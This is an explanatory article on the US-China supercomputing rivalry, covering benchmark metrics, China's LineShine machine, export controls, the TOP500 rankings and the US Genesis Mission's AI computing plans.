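# The Supercomputing Race Between the United States and China and Its Consequences for AI Safety

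## How computing power is measured

A supercomputer uses thousands of processors to work on one problem at the same time. Governments have long bought supercomputers for weapons research, weather forecasting and basic science. The United States and China have competed to have the fastest since at least 2010, when China first took the top place in the TOP500, a ranking published every June and November. More recently, companies have built AI clusters, large computers that train and run systems such as chatbots. Both come up in arguments about which country leads and how the rivalry between the two countries affects AI safety. The speeds quoted for the two kinds of machine do not mean the same thing, though people often treat them as if they did.

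In June 2026 a Chinese machine called LineShine entered the TOP500 list in first place. TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) gives its speed as 2.198 exaflop/s, compared with 1.809 for El Capitan, the American machine that previously led the list. Yet Jimmy Goodrich, a fellow at a University of California institute on global conflict and cooperation, told Reuters that if the big cloud companies entered their systems, LineShine "would not crack the top five". Telegraph India (2026), which carried the interview, also reports that LineShine came fourth on a test that more closely resembles AI work. A machine's rank therefore depends on which systems are entered and what kind of computation the test measures.

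### Operations and number formats

The unit of computing work is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with a decimal point. The total work in a task, such as making an AI model, is measured in FLOP, and a computer's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). A petaflop/s is 10¹⁵ operations per second, and an exaflop/s is 10¹⁸, or a billion billion. Press reports usually drop the "per second" and write "exaflops", which makes a speed look like an amount of work.

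What counts as one operation depends on the length of the numbers. A number stored in 64 bits (FP64, or double precision) has about sixteen significant decimal digits, and one stored in 16 bits has about three. Four bits can represent only sixteen different values. Shorter numbers take up less memory and need smaller circuits, so a chip can do many more operations on them each second.

Simulations generally need 64-bit numbers. A model of flowing air or water moves forward in small time steps, each starting from the result of the one before, so rounding errors can build up. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), the computer scientist Jack Dongarra describes a turbulence simulation that ran for 1.5 million steps on LineShine. Its programmers stored the data at 32 bits to save space but used 64 bits for the critical part of the calculation.

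Neural networks can use much shorter numbers. A network is a very large collection of numerical weights, and no single weight has to be exact for the output to be good. During training, the computer repeatedly runs examples through the network, measures the error and adjusts the weights slightly. During inference, it runs the trained network to answer a request. Engineers mostly train networks with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers and may use 4-bit numbers for inference.

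Most of this work runs on accelerators, chips that do many simple calculations at once. The most common kind is the graphics processing unit, or GPU. The same GPUs can have very different speeds depending on how many bits they use for each number. OLCF, the computing centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, lists three speeds for Lux, its new AI machine with more than 4,000 GPUs: 317 petaflop/s at 64 bits for simulation, 20 exaflop/s at 8 bits for training and 40 exaflop/s at 4 bits for inference. The highest is about 126 times the lowest. The gap is wider for a rack of 144 GPUs that NVIDIA, the largest maker of AI chips, sells to research centres. NVIDIA (2026) rates it at more than 7 exaflop/s of "AI for science" and 5 petaflop/s at 64 bits, a ratio of about 1,400.

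LineShine gains far less speed from using shorter numbers. It has no separate accelerators, only general-purpose processors with built-in units for multiplying blocks of numbers. Dongarra gives its peak as 2.7 exaflop/s at 64 bits, 5.4 at 32 and 11 at 16, so each halving of the length only doubles the speed. The designers of Lux's chips devoted much more of the circuitry to short numbers because their customers wanted it for AI.

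### What the benchmarks test

Those figures are all peaks, which measure what the chips could do if every circuit were busy at every moment. Real programs fall short of the peak by different amounts. Scientific American's *China’s LineShine supercomputer tops global rankings* notes that El Capitan has a higher 64-bit peak than LineShine, 2.821 exaflop/s against 2.736. LineShine took first place because it reached 80 per cent of its peak on the test, while El Capitan reached 64 per cent.

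The TOP500 ranks supercomputers by their speed on High Performance Linpack (HPL), a test in which the computer uses 64-bit numbers to solve a dense system of *n* linear equations in *n* unknowns, where almost none of the coefficients are zero. The usual method, Gaussian elimination, takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations, and dividing that count by the time taken gives the speed. Dongarra reports that *n* was 37,647,359 for LineShine's run. At 64 bits each, the coefficients alone fill about 11 of the machine's roughly 13 petabytes of memory, and the solution takes about 3.6 × 10²² FLOP, or four and a half hours at the measured speed. HPL scores are high because the processors use each number many times after fetching it from memory.

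Unlike HPL, many scientific programs solve equations in which nearly all the coefficients are zero. In a weather model, for example, the air at one point depends mainly on the air at the points beside it. The High Performance Conjugate Gradient benchmark, or HPCG, has this pattern. The processors do little arithmetic on each number they fetch and spend most of their time waiting for memory, so speeds are much lower. LineShine ranks first with 22 petaflop/s, 1 per cent of its HPL score. The order of the other machines also changes. Fugaku, a Japanese machine, ranks ninth on HPL but third in TOP500's *HPCG* (2026), because it keeps 3.6 per cent of its HPL speed.

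HPL-MxP is the test on which LineShine came fourth. The computer again solves a dense system, but it does most of the elimination in shorter numbers and then corrects the answer in repeated steps until it is as accurate as a 64-bit solution. Chips with strong low-precision circuits therefore do well. These are the June 2026 results for the four machines at the top of the list:

| Machine | HPL, 64-bit (exaflop/s) | HPCG, 64-bit (petaflop/s) | HPL-MxP, mixed precision (exaflop/s) |
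|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine (China) | 2.198 | 22.00 | 7.92 |
| El Capitan (US) | 1.809 | 17.41 | 16.7 |
| Frontier (US) | 1.353 | 14.05 | 11.4 |
| Aurora (US) | 1.012 | 5.61 | 11.6 |

Aurora's HPL score is less than half of LineShine's, but its HPL-MxP score is almost 50 per cent higher. CHIE-4's standing against LineShine changes even more between the two benchmarks. CHIE-4, which belongs to the Japanese company SoftBank and uses recent Nvidia GPUs, ranked 21st on the June list with 6 per cent of LineShine's HPL speed. TOP500 reports that mixed precision made it 24.4 times faster, which is about 3.3 exaflop/s, or 42 per cent of LineShine's HPL-MxP score.

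The list's organisers warn that no single number can show a computer's overall performance (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *The supercomputer race no longer means what it used to*). But 64-bit speed is a sensible measure for the work that governments buy these machines to do. The US government uses El Capitan to develop and maintain its nuclear weapons. According to Dongarra, researchers have used LineShine to simulate the whole Earth's atmosphere, oceans, land and ice on a one-kilometre grid at about one simulated year per day, and to follow 1.34 trillion atoms and their magnetic spins in a crystal of iron and germanium. A country that leads on HPL has a real advantage in this kind of work, and a larger one if it also leads on HPCG.

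### How long a training run would take

For AI the more useful question is how long a given machine would need to train a given model. The answer comes from a short formula:

training compute (FLOP) = number of chips × peak speed of each chip (FLOP/s) × share of peak achieved × time (seconds)

The peak has to be the one for the number format in use. The share of peak accounts for breakdowns and for the time that chips spend waiting for data or for one another.

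Take a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. That is what the research organisation Epoch AI estimated for Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and it was Epoch's largest published estimate for any model as of September 2025. It is about 14,000 times the work in LineShine's HPL run. Suppose a company has 200,000 chips of the class of Nvidia's H100, a GPU that does about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16 bits, and gets 40 per cent of the peak out of them. The cluster then does 200,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, and the run takes 6.25 million seconds, or about 72 days. The same sum for the government machines gives much longer times:

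| Machine | Number format | Speed assumed | Time for 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200,000 H100-class chips | 16-bit | 80 exaflop/s (40% of peak) | 72 days |
| El Capitan | Mixed precision | 16.7 exaflop/s (full HPL-MxP speed) | 11 months |
| Lux | 8-bit | 8 exaflop/s (40% of peak) | 2 years |
| LineShine | Mixed precision, mainly 16-bit | 7.92 exaflop/s (full HPL-MxP speed) | 2 years |
| LineShine | 16-bit | 4.4 exaflop/s (40% of peak) | 3.6 years |

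The figures of two years for LineShine and eleven months for El Capitan are both generous. A benchmark is one well-understood calculation that engineers tune for months and then run for hours. In a training run, the chips must also read in data, exchange their adjustments to the weights at every step, save their progress and recover when parts fail. LineShine's HPL-MxP score is 72 per cent of its 16-bit peak, and a long training run is unlikely to come near that. The last row assumes 40 per cent for LineShine, as for the H100 cluster. That may be fair, since Dongarra reports that LineShine's software can keep the matrix units more than 40 per cent busy on some calculations of the kind AI models use, though this result is for single pieces of code and not a whole run.

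The two-year estimate for Lux isn't directly comparable with the H100 figure, because it assumes 8-bit numbers and the H100 figure assumes 16-bit ones. Lux is probably half as fast at 16 bits, in which case the run would take about four years. LineShine and Lux would then be close at equal precision, even though LineShine leads the TOP500 with an HPL score ten times as high. Lux entered the list in November 2026 at number 14, with 220.79 petaflop/s on HPL, according to TechRadar's *AMD opens up its new Lux supercomputer* (2026).

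LineShine's 16-bit peak equals that of about 11,000 H100-class chips. Epoch converts the chips at each large AI site into the number of H100s with the same computing power. ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the two largest sites in Epoch's data, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, had the equivalent of 2.12 million H100s combined. On average, each has roughly a hundred times LineShine's capacity for AI work. The conversion is rough because it depends on the number format used, but no choice of format would close a gap that large.

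Goodrich's remark went further than this. He was speaking of a list that ranks by HPL, so he meant that private clusters would beat LineShine even at 64-bit arithmetic. Nobody can check this claim, because most of the companies have never entered the list. Microsoft is the only large cloud firm in the top ten, with a system called Eagle that TOP500 (2026) ranked seventh in June. Goodrich is probably right, though, because the private clusters have so many GPUs. The Nvidia rack described above delivers about 35 teraflop/s (35 × 10¹² FLOP/s) per GPU at 64 bits, so 100,000 such GPUs would have a 64-bit peak near 3.5 exaflop/s, more than LineShine's 2.7. It is unclear whether five companies could each turn a peak like that into a winning HPL score, and they have little reason to find out, because the test would take a cluster away from paying work.

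The list omits Chinese AI clusters as well as American ones. In July 2026 engineers in Zhengzhou completed Sugon 8000, which Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) describes as the country's first domestically developed AI cluster with 100,000 accelerators. When the next ranking came out in November, TOP500 (2026) noted that China had reported no big system besides LineShine. The list is therefore a misleading guide to both countries' AI capacity. China's one large entry is poorly suited to training AI models, and the machines China does use for training are absent.

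### Totals in different formats

The same mistake also occurs on a larger scale, when people compare totals. In late 2025 Nvidia and the US Department of Energy announced two machines for Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois: Solstice, with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, and Equinox, with 10,000. Together they were to deliver 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* said this would make the pair more powerful than Frontier or El Capitan, but noted that it was unclear whether the figure was an HPL result.

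The 2,200 exaflop/s figure for Nvidia and Oracle's 110,000 Blackwell GPUs was almost certainly for 4-bit or 8-bit numbers, according to HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer*. A comparison with Horizon, a university machine in Texas with 4,000 Blackwell GPUs, suggests it was for 4-bit numbers. Porter (2025), in *NVIDIA Accelerates AI for Over 80 New Science Systems Worldwide*, gives Horizon's speed as 80 exaflop/s at 4 bits, which is 20 petaflop/s per GPU. At that rate, 110,000 GPUs make exactly 2,200 exaflop/s.

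Nvidia also said that Solstice alone, at 2,000 exaflops, would have "more AI flops than the entire top500 combined", according to ITPro's *Nvidia just announced new supercomputers and an open AI model family* (2025). The 2,000 is a 4-bit peak, so it is not comparable with the TOP500's published total, which is a sum of measured 64-bit speeds. That total was 19.57 exaflop/s in November 2026, according to Shilov (2026), in *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown*, and dividing 2,000 by it would make Solstice seem about a hundred times as fast as the whole list. In Nvidia's own like-for-like comparison, the ratio is about one and a half. Porter puts Solstice at 1,000 exaflop/s for AI training and the whole list of June 2025, counted in the same way, at around 650. Even that ratio deserves some caution, because Nvidia does not show how it arrived at the 650 and was selling the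 chips.

When AMD and the Energy Department announced Lux, Oak Ridge's director, Stephen Streiffer, told Reuters that it would have three times the AI performance of El Capitan. SiliconANGLE (2025) printed this claim beside El Capitan's benchmark result of 16.7 exaflop/s, but none of the published figures gives a ratio of three. Lux's 4-bit peak is 2.4 times that result and its 8-bit peak is 1.2 times. On HPL, Lux has about an eighth of El Capitan's speed. Streiffer may have been comparing other figures, but readers can't identify them because the claim doesn't specify a number format.

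Official statistics can also omit the number format. In October 2026 Xie Cun, an official of China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, announced that the country's "intelligent computing capacity" had reached 2,592 exaflops by the end of September, up 146 per cent in a year. *China’s LineShine retains top world supercomputer ranking, leads two global benchmarks* (Ma, 2026) reports this total without a number format, alongside LineShine's 2.198 exaflops. The ratio between the two figures, nearly 1,200, is meaningless as a comparison of China's AI capacity with its fastest supercomputer. The national total equals about 2.6 million H100-class chips if the ministry counts 16-bit operations, but about 1.3 million if it counts 8-bit operations, which an H100 performs about twice as fast.

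## How supercomputers became a contest between the two countries

In November 2010 Tianhe-1A, in Tianjin, reached 2.57 petaflop/s and became the first Chinese computer to lead the TOP500. The Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT) designed it, but most of its speed came from American chips: 14,336 Intel Xeon processors and 7,168 Nvidia GPUs. NUDT's main contribution was the network that connected them. LineShine, which leads the list now, runs on processors designed in China. The change came partly from American refusals to sell chips to Chinese centres and partly from Chinese plans that predate those refusals.

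Eleven machines have held first place since 2010. The speeds below are the ones with which each first took the lead.

| First led | Machine | Country | HPL speed (petaflop/s) | Main processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | China | 2.57 | Intel CPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
| Jun 2011 | K computer | Japan | 8.16 | Fujitsu CPUs |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | US | 16.3 | IBM CPUs |
| Nov 2012 | Titan | US | 17.6 | AMD CPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
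| Jun 2013 | Tianhe-2 | China | 33.9 | Intel CPUs and accelerators |
| Jun 2016 | Sunway TaihuLight | China | 93.0 | Chinese SW26010 CPUs |
| Jun 2018 | Summit | US | 122 | IBM CPUs, Nvidia GPUs |
| Jun 2020 | Fugaku | Japan | 416 | Fujitsu CPUs |
| Jun 2022 | Frontier | US | 1,102 | AMD CPUs and GPUs |
| Nov 2024 | El Capitan | US | 1,742 | AMD combined CPU-GPU chips |
| Jun 2026 | LineShine | China | 2,198 | Chinese LX2 CPUs |

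Over these 33 lists the United States has led 14 times, China 13 and Japan 6.

### The refusal to sell Intel chips

Tianhe-2, NUDT's next machine, took first place in June 2013, when it was nearly twice as fast as Titan, and kept the lead for three years. It contained 32,000 Xeon processors and 48,000 Xeon Phi accelerators, all made by Intel. NUDT planned to raise its peak speed to about 100 petaflop/s with Intel's next generation of accelerators.

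The US government stopped the upgrade by refusing Intel's application for a licence to ship the chips. The Commerce Department had told Intel in August 2014 that it needed the licence, and the refusal became public in April 2015. In February 2015 the department had also put NUDT and the supercomputing centres in Changsha, Guangzhou and Tianjin on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations to which American firms may not export listed goods without a licence. It said that NUDT had used American parts to build Tianhe-1A and Tianhe-2, and that it believed the two machines were used in "nuclear explosive activities", a legal term that covers the design and testing of nuclear weapons.

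Sixteen months after that notice, Sunway TaihuLight took first place with a processor designed in China. It stood in Wuxi, near Shanghai, and reached 93 petaflop/s, nearly three times the speed of Tianhe-2. Dongarra lists 40,960 processors of 260 cores each and a power draw of 15.3 megawatts (MW). The machine's memory was a serious weakness. Each processor had only 32 gigabytes of slow memory, so TaihuLight reached only 0.371 petaflop/s on the memory-bound HPCG benchmark. The older Tianhe-2, which used Intel chips, did better on that test.

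### The American exascale programme

President Obama created the National Strategic Computing Initiative by executive order in July 2015. Its first objective was an exascale machine, about a hundred times as powerful as the 10-petaflop/s systems of the time. Obama presented the programme as a way to maintain American leadership and economic competitiveness. In 2016 the Energy Department began its Exascale Computing Project to pay for the software and for research at American chip companies.

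TaihuLight's debut made the American effort more urgent. In September 2016 the National Security Agency and the Energy Department called a meeting of specialists, who warned that the United States was likely to lose its lead in high-performance computing without more investment. Later that year the managers of the exascale project moved their target for a first machine from 2023 to 2021. Frontier, at Oak Ridge, passed one exaflop/s in 2022, and Aurora and El Capitan followed.

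Don Clark, a technology journalist, reports that fast machines in China and Japan have regularly led the Energy Department and other agencies to push for more supercomputing money. He counts the Genesis Mission, the Trump administration's programme to use national-laboratory supercomputers for AI and research, among these responses. Because a foreign lead helps the American laboratories argue for funding, their accounts of the size of the threat call for some caution.

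El Capitan shows why the US government wants such machines. Capacity Media's *El Capitan topples Frontier as a new exascale supercomputer leads the Top500* reports that the Energy Department approved the $600 million project in 2019. The money comes from the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the department that looks after nuclear warheads. The Lawrence Livermore laboratory uses the machine to check whether the warheads remain safe and reliable and to train AI models for classified projects. A smaller sister machine, Tuolumne, is used for unclassified work on subjects such as climate and cancer drugs.

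This use of supercomputers grew after the United States stopped nuclear test explosions in 1992. Warheads age, and engineers have to replace parts that nobody makes any more. Without a test, the laboratories have to calculate whether a cracked component or a new material would change how the weapon compresses and detonates. Designers of hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound, have a similar need. At those speeds, the surrounding air gets so hot that air molecules break apart, and wind tunnels can reproduce these conditions only partly and briefly.

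### The Entity List and China's withdrawal

In June 2019, the Commerce Department went on to list Sugon, one of China's main supercomputer makers, and three related companies that made processors with technology licensed from AMD. It also listed the Wuxi Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, which had helped develop the Sunway machines. The department said that Sugon, the institute and NUDT were leading China's effort to build an exascale computer, that Sugon had publicly acknowledged military customers, and that the institute belonged to a research arm of the Chinese military.

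In April 2021 the department listed seven more organisations: the national supercomputing centres in Jinan, Shenzhen, Wuxi and Zhengzhou, and three chip designers, including Phytium and Sunway Microelectronics. It accused them of helping to build supercomputers for China's military and for programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. The Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, said nuclear and hypersonic weapons were among the systems that depend on such computers.

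The accusations are plausible, because any nuclear power with large computers has reason to use them this way, but the department published little evidence about particular calculations. The activity it objected to is similar to what Livermore does openly. Washington was refusing to help a rival with military work, whether or not that work was legitimate. The same centres run civilian science, so the listings cut off weather and materials researchers along with any weapons designers.

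Around this time China's largest machines disappeared from the TOP500, though sources give dates ranging from 2019 to 2023. Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs* (2026) puts the last Chinese HPL submission before LineShine in 2019. Tom's Hardware's *China tops the list of fastest supercomputers with a CPU-only behemoth* says China stopped submitting its fastest systems around 2021, and Reuters, in Telegraph India, dates the end of submissions to 2023. The flagships probably disappeared first and ordinary commercial systems later. In November 2019 China had 228 systems on the list and the United States had 117. By November 2026 China had 18 and the United States had 163, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

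The Next Platform (2025) notes that China's national laboratories boycott the TOP500 list even if they run HPL when they install a system. Tom's Hardware reports that Chinese researchers told Dongarra, who helped found the list, that they were not allowed to submit, and that the aim was to avoid American attention. This motive fits the order of events, since the American notices of 2015 and 2019 had already cited the record-setting machines and the exascale plans.

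Some of the missing machines appear in scientific papers. OceanLight, the successor to TaihuLight, and NUDT's Tianhe-3 both appeared in papers entered for the Gordon Bell Prize, an annual award for scientific computing. *Breaking the Training Barrier of Billion-Parameter Universal Machine Learning Interatomic Potentials* (2026) describes training AI models of the forces between atoms on LineShine and on a second exascale machine, the China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer. The second machine has 5,632 nodes (separate computers within the system), each with eight GPU-type accelerators, or about 45,000 in total. The paper does not name the maker of the accelerators.

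insideHPC's *TOP500* (2025) treats it as known that China has several machines of this class. But the five at the top of the list are the only ones with publicly verified results, as Associated Press' *For the first time since 2017, it's China, not the U.S* (2026) points out, and China's own ranking adds to the doubt. Global Times' *China's LineShine retains top supercomputer ranking in the world* (2026) reports that LineShine was 4.5 times as fast as the system that led the Chinese TOP100 in 2025, which puts that system at about 0.49 exaflop/s. Either the domestic list also leaves out the secret machines, or they have never completed an exascale run of the benchmark. The scientific papers make the first explanation more likely, but they can't settle the machines' HPL speeds.

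### LineShine

China took first place in two supercomputing rankings in the same week of June 2026, one with LineShine and the other with a storage system built by Sugon, a company under American restrictions since 2019. Sugon's system led the IO500, which ranks how fast supercomputers read and write data, ahead of the storage at Argonne National Laboratory, home of Aurora. *ISC'26 recap* (Lockwood, 2026) concludes that China has moved on from filling the gaps left by export controls and is building leading hardware and software for its own use.

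LineShine is at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, one of the centres the Commerce Department listed in 2021. The centre's first large machine, Nebulae, used Nvidia GPUs. According to Lockwood, construction on the new site began in November 2022, one month after the United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China. Hardware development began in 2023, according to Dongarra, and engineers first switched the machine on in December 2025. LineShine's chief designer, Lu Yutong of Sun Yat-sen University, had earlier worked on Tianhe-2.

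The measured run used 13,789,440 cores. Each LX2 processor has 304 cores, so the run used 45,360 processors, two to a node. Every core has its own matrix circuits, which take the place of accelerators. The processor package also contains 32 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory, made of stacked chips that deliver data much faster than ordinary memory. The faster memory addresses the weakness of TaihuLight. LineShine is 24 times as fast as TaihuLight on HPL and 59 times as fast on HPCG.

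El Capitan turns out to be a machine of almost the same size. Dongarra's figures give each of its AMD chips a 64-bit peak of 62.7 teraflop/s, compared with 60.3 for an LX2, and it has about 45,000 of them. LineShine won by reaching a higher share of its peak, but it used much more electricity:

| | LineShine | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| HPL speed | 2.198 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| Power during the run | 42.2 MW | 29.7 MW |
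| Speed per watt | 52.1 gigaflop/s | 60.9 gigaflop/s |

LineShine was 21 per cent faster than El Capitan and drew 42 per cent more power. At El Capitan's efficiency, the same result would have taken about 36 MW. Most of LineShine's demand comes from its processors. Dongarra gives a figure of 690 watts for each, so together they would draw 31 MW, more than the whole of El Capitan.

In June 2026, LineShine ranked first on HPL but only fourth on the mixed-precision benchmark. The HPL top ten did not change in November, so LineShine stayed first.

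### Why China entered it

Specialists were less surprised by the machine's speed than by the decision to publish it. Addison Snell, who runs the supercomputing research firm Intersect360, told Reuters that he had expected a Chinese machine to be capable of taking first place but had not expected its builders to "want recognition for it".

The Shenzhen centre presents the result as proof of self-reliance. In a statement quoted in Liu's *Chinese supercomputer powered by homegrown chips tops US models in global ranking*, it called LineShine "a historic leap" in overcoming foreign technology restrictions and building hardware and software under Chinese control. The builders also had professional reasons to publish. They used the machine to support 14 entries for the Gordon Bell Prize and its climate counterpart, and Sun Yat-sen University's *SYSU-Led Supercomputer LineShine Tops 2026 TOP500 Global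 Ranking* (2026) prominently credits Lu's team.

Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California thinks China is trying to influence policy and hopes "to convince the world export controls are useless by hoping we ignore the details". By details he means the machine's lack of advanced AI chips and how far it falls short of the largest American AI clusters. He is right that first place on HPL is weak evidence about the controls on AI chips, which are meant to limit a different kind of computing. His account of the motive is a guess, though, and it is compatible with the centre's own, since a government can be proud of a machine and also hope that it discourages sanctions.

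Dongarra heard a more mundane explanation when he visited China. The designers told him, Clark reports, that they had built LineShine without government funding and so thought they were free to submit it. This is hard to take literally, because China's science ministry founded the Shenzhen centre in 2009 and Lockwood describes the company that built the machine as the centre's cloud-services arm. The designers may have meant that no money came from the national supercomputing programme, whose machines remain off the list. If so, LineShine's entry may be an exception to China's policy of secrecy rather than the end of it. No second large Chinese machine joined the November list, which also suggests that LineShine was an exception.

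### Did the refusals make China self-sufficient?

Many accounts of LineShine draw a lesson about sanctions. The Next Web's *China takes the supercomputer crown without US chips* argues that American restrictions meant to slow China have sped up its drive for self-sufficiency. Jon Peddie Research's *China builds exascale supercomputer without GPUs* makes the weaker claim that the machine proves controls did not stop China's ambitions in supercomputing. Dongarra told Clark that the limits on GPUs and chipmaking equipment caused China to invest in its own designs.

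Work on TaihuLight must have begun before the United States blocked Intel's sales to Chinese supercomputing centres in February 2015, though the story usually begins with that refusal. TaihuLight was running sixteen months later, and a new high-end processor normally takes several years to get from first design to mass production. Sunway BlueLight, installed in Jinan in 2011, had already used an earlier processor from the same family, at a time when Chinese centres could still buy from Intel. The refusal may have brought TaihuLight more money or attention in its last year of development.

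The upgrade of Tianhe-2 supports the claim better. NUDT had intended to buy Intel accelerators, but the United States refused to allow the sale, so NUDT replaced the old accelerators with the Matrix-2000, a chip of its own design. The upgraded machine reached 61.4 petaflop/s in 2018. The refusal led NUDT to develop an alternative to Intel's product, at least for one machine. It also delayed the upgrade by two years or more, and American officials had wanted a delay.

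The timing suggests that the controls may have influenced the choice of processors for LineShine. Its centre, which had once used Nvidia GPUs, came under restrictions in 2021, started a new building in late 2022 and filled it with Chinese processors. Without the controls it might well have bought American chips again. But Japan was free to buy GPUs and still built Fugaku without them, and that machine led the world. The China New-generation Intelligent Supercomputer has 45,000 GPU-type accelerators, so Chinese centres under the same controls were not all forced into CPU-only designs. The Chinese government had also made home-grown processors a national goal in its science plan of 2006, nine years before the Intel refusal. The controls probably made that policy more urgent and removed the easy alternative of buying American chips, but nobody can say how far China would have got without them.

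It is also uncertain how self-sufficient LineShine is. Clark reports that the LX2's instruction set, the basic commands it can execute, is licensed from the British company Arm. Lu says that the processors and the high-bandwidth memory are Chinese, but her team has not disclosed who made the processors or which manufacturing process they used.

Circumstantial evidence suggests that Huawei designed the chip. Jon Peddie Research attributes it to the company, and Tom's Hardware says the project's pilot phase reportedly ran on servers with Huawei's Kunpeng processors. Lockwood lists two pieces of Huawei software on the machine, a mathematics library and a program for passing messages between nodes. That would be natural if Huawei had designed the chip, but another designer of Arm processors could also have adopted the software.

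Tom's Hardware considers SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, the obvious candidate to have made the chip, using a 7-nanometre-class process. It infers this by elimination, because the export controls bar Chinese supercomputer builders from using the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC and the most advanced lithography machines. Nobody has published an examination of the chip. Even if SMIC did make it, the company's production lines depend on imported equipment, so "domestic" would apply to the chip's design and place of manufacture but not to its whole supply chain.

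LineShine does not show that China can make the millions of chips that AI companies need, or make them at a reasonable cost. Its benchmark run needed about 91,000 compute dies (the pieces of silicon that hold the cores), two for each processor. A chipmaker can supply that many even if a large share of its output is faulty, as long as the customer will pay for the waste.

Goodrich wants Washington to respond with stronger controls on "the export and manufacturing of CPUs for the China market", and told Clark that their absence was a loophole. American firms already need a licence to send processors to the Shenzhen centre because it is on the Entity List. His proposal would also cover other Chinese buyers and foreign factories that make processors to Chinese designs. A manufacturing rule might have stopped LineShine if a foreign factory made the LX2, perhaps through an intermediary. If SMIC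 made it, only tighter limits on chipmaking equipment could have stopped LineShine.

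## What each government is building now

The US Energy Department is ordering a few large machines for its laboratories and asking companies to pay much of the cost. These machines hardly change the country's total computing power, because American companies spend so much of their own money on computing. The Chinese government sets targets and locations for data centres, which local governments, state-owned telecom companies and private firms build. Public and private money are harder to separate in China than in the US.

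### The Genesis Mission

President Trump created the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025 with the executive order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025). In it, he says the United States is in "a race for global technology dominance" in AI, though he does not name China. He calls for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project".

The Genesis Mission aims to train scientific AI models on the government's large collections of scientific data. It also aims to build AI agents, which are programs that carry out a series of steps by themselves, to test hypotheses and run parts of experiments. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Launches ‘Genesis Mission’ to Transform American Science and Innovation* (2025) gives the goal as doubling the productivity and impact of American research.

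The Genesis Mission resembles the Manhattan Project only loosely. The Manhattan Project worked in secret towards one product and cost about $2 billion, close to $30 billion in today's money. The Genesis Mission has at least twenty goals and invites universities and companies to join. The order provides no money, so funding depends on what Congress appropriates. The Energy Department and its laboratories did grow out of the Manhattan Project, however, and some of the laboratories still design nuclear weapons.

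The order's main practical requirement is a shared computing system, the American Science and Security Platform. It would connect the laboratories' supercomputers and secure cloud services to federal data, AI models for particular sciences and robotic laboratories. An AI agent might propose a new alloy, simulate it on a supercomputer, send the recipe to a robotic laboratory and use the result to choose the next recipe. The Energy Secretary had 60 days to list at least 20 scientific challenges in fields including biotechnology, nuclear energy and semiconductors. He had 270 days, until 21 August 2026, to try to demonstrate a first version of the platform on one of them, and could use existing computers to do it.

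The order's security provisions cover people and data. The Energy Secretary must run the platform under the rules for classified information, supply chains and federal cybersecurity. Outside partners must meet uniform access rules, including export controls, and every user must pass strict vetting. Four months later, the Department of Energy's slide deck *DOE Genesis Mission Launched* (2026) showed that an expert group was still working out the cybersecurity and vetting plan.

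These measures would make it harder for a foreign government to steal data or models. But the order doesn't require anyone to test how the AI agents behave before letting them direct experiments, even though biotechnology is a priority field. The closest provision requires the Secretary to review the technical and operational standards that robotic laboratories need.

### Projects and money

*DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission* (Burt, 2026) describes the mission's first 278 projects and its first summit, in July 2026, where the White House science adviser Michael Kratsios spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments. The $5 billion is not a new appropriation, since commitments may include money that agencies already had or that Congress has yet to approve. The clearest dedicated appropriation is the $150 million that a budget law gave the Department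 of Energy in July 2025, before the mission began, for scientific AI models and a shared science cloud.

By October the first-year total had reached 297 projects. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026) lists twelve larger awards totaling $159 million, or about $13 million each. ("Super Intelligence" has been the administration's official term for AI since September 2026 and does not imply greater-than-human ability.) One team will build a computer model of a fusion device to plan its operation, another will expand a database of RNA structures fivefold, and a third will develop software that runs particle accelerators without an operator.

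Some of the mission's aims are military. According to Burt, the challenges Kratsios announced include faster design of weapons systems, early detection of biological threats, and laboratories that run themselves.

Partners have also pledged contributions, many of them in kind. Microsoft promised $60 million, of which $40 million is credit for its own cloud and AI services over three years. AMD and the department share the cost of two machines, Lux and Discovery, in a $1 billion deal. Converge Digest's *HPE to Build Discovery Supercomputer and Lux AI Cluster for ORNL* describes that sum as combined public and private investment. It is unclear from either pledge how much cash the partners will contribute.

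### The American machines

The department has announced at least seven large machines since May 2025. Lux is the only one known to be open to users.

| Machine | Laboratory | Main chips | Announced size | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | AMD MI355X | More than 4,000 GPUs | Open since November 2026 |
| Equinox | Argonne, Illinois | Nvidia Blackwell | 10,000 GPUs | Due in 2026; still in planning at the end of June |
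| Solstice | Argonne, Illinois | Nvidia Blackwell | 100,000 GPUs | In planning, no date |
| Doudna | Lawrence Berkeley, California | Nvidia Vera Rubin | Ten times its predecessor's scientific output (goal) | Announced for 2026 |
| Mission | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia Vera Rubin | — | Announced for 2027 |
| Vision | Los Alamos, New Mexico | Nvidia Vera Rubin | — | Announced |
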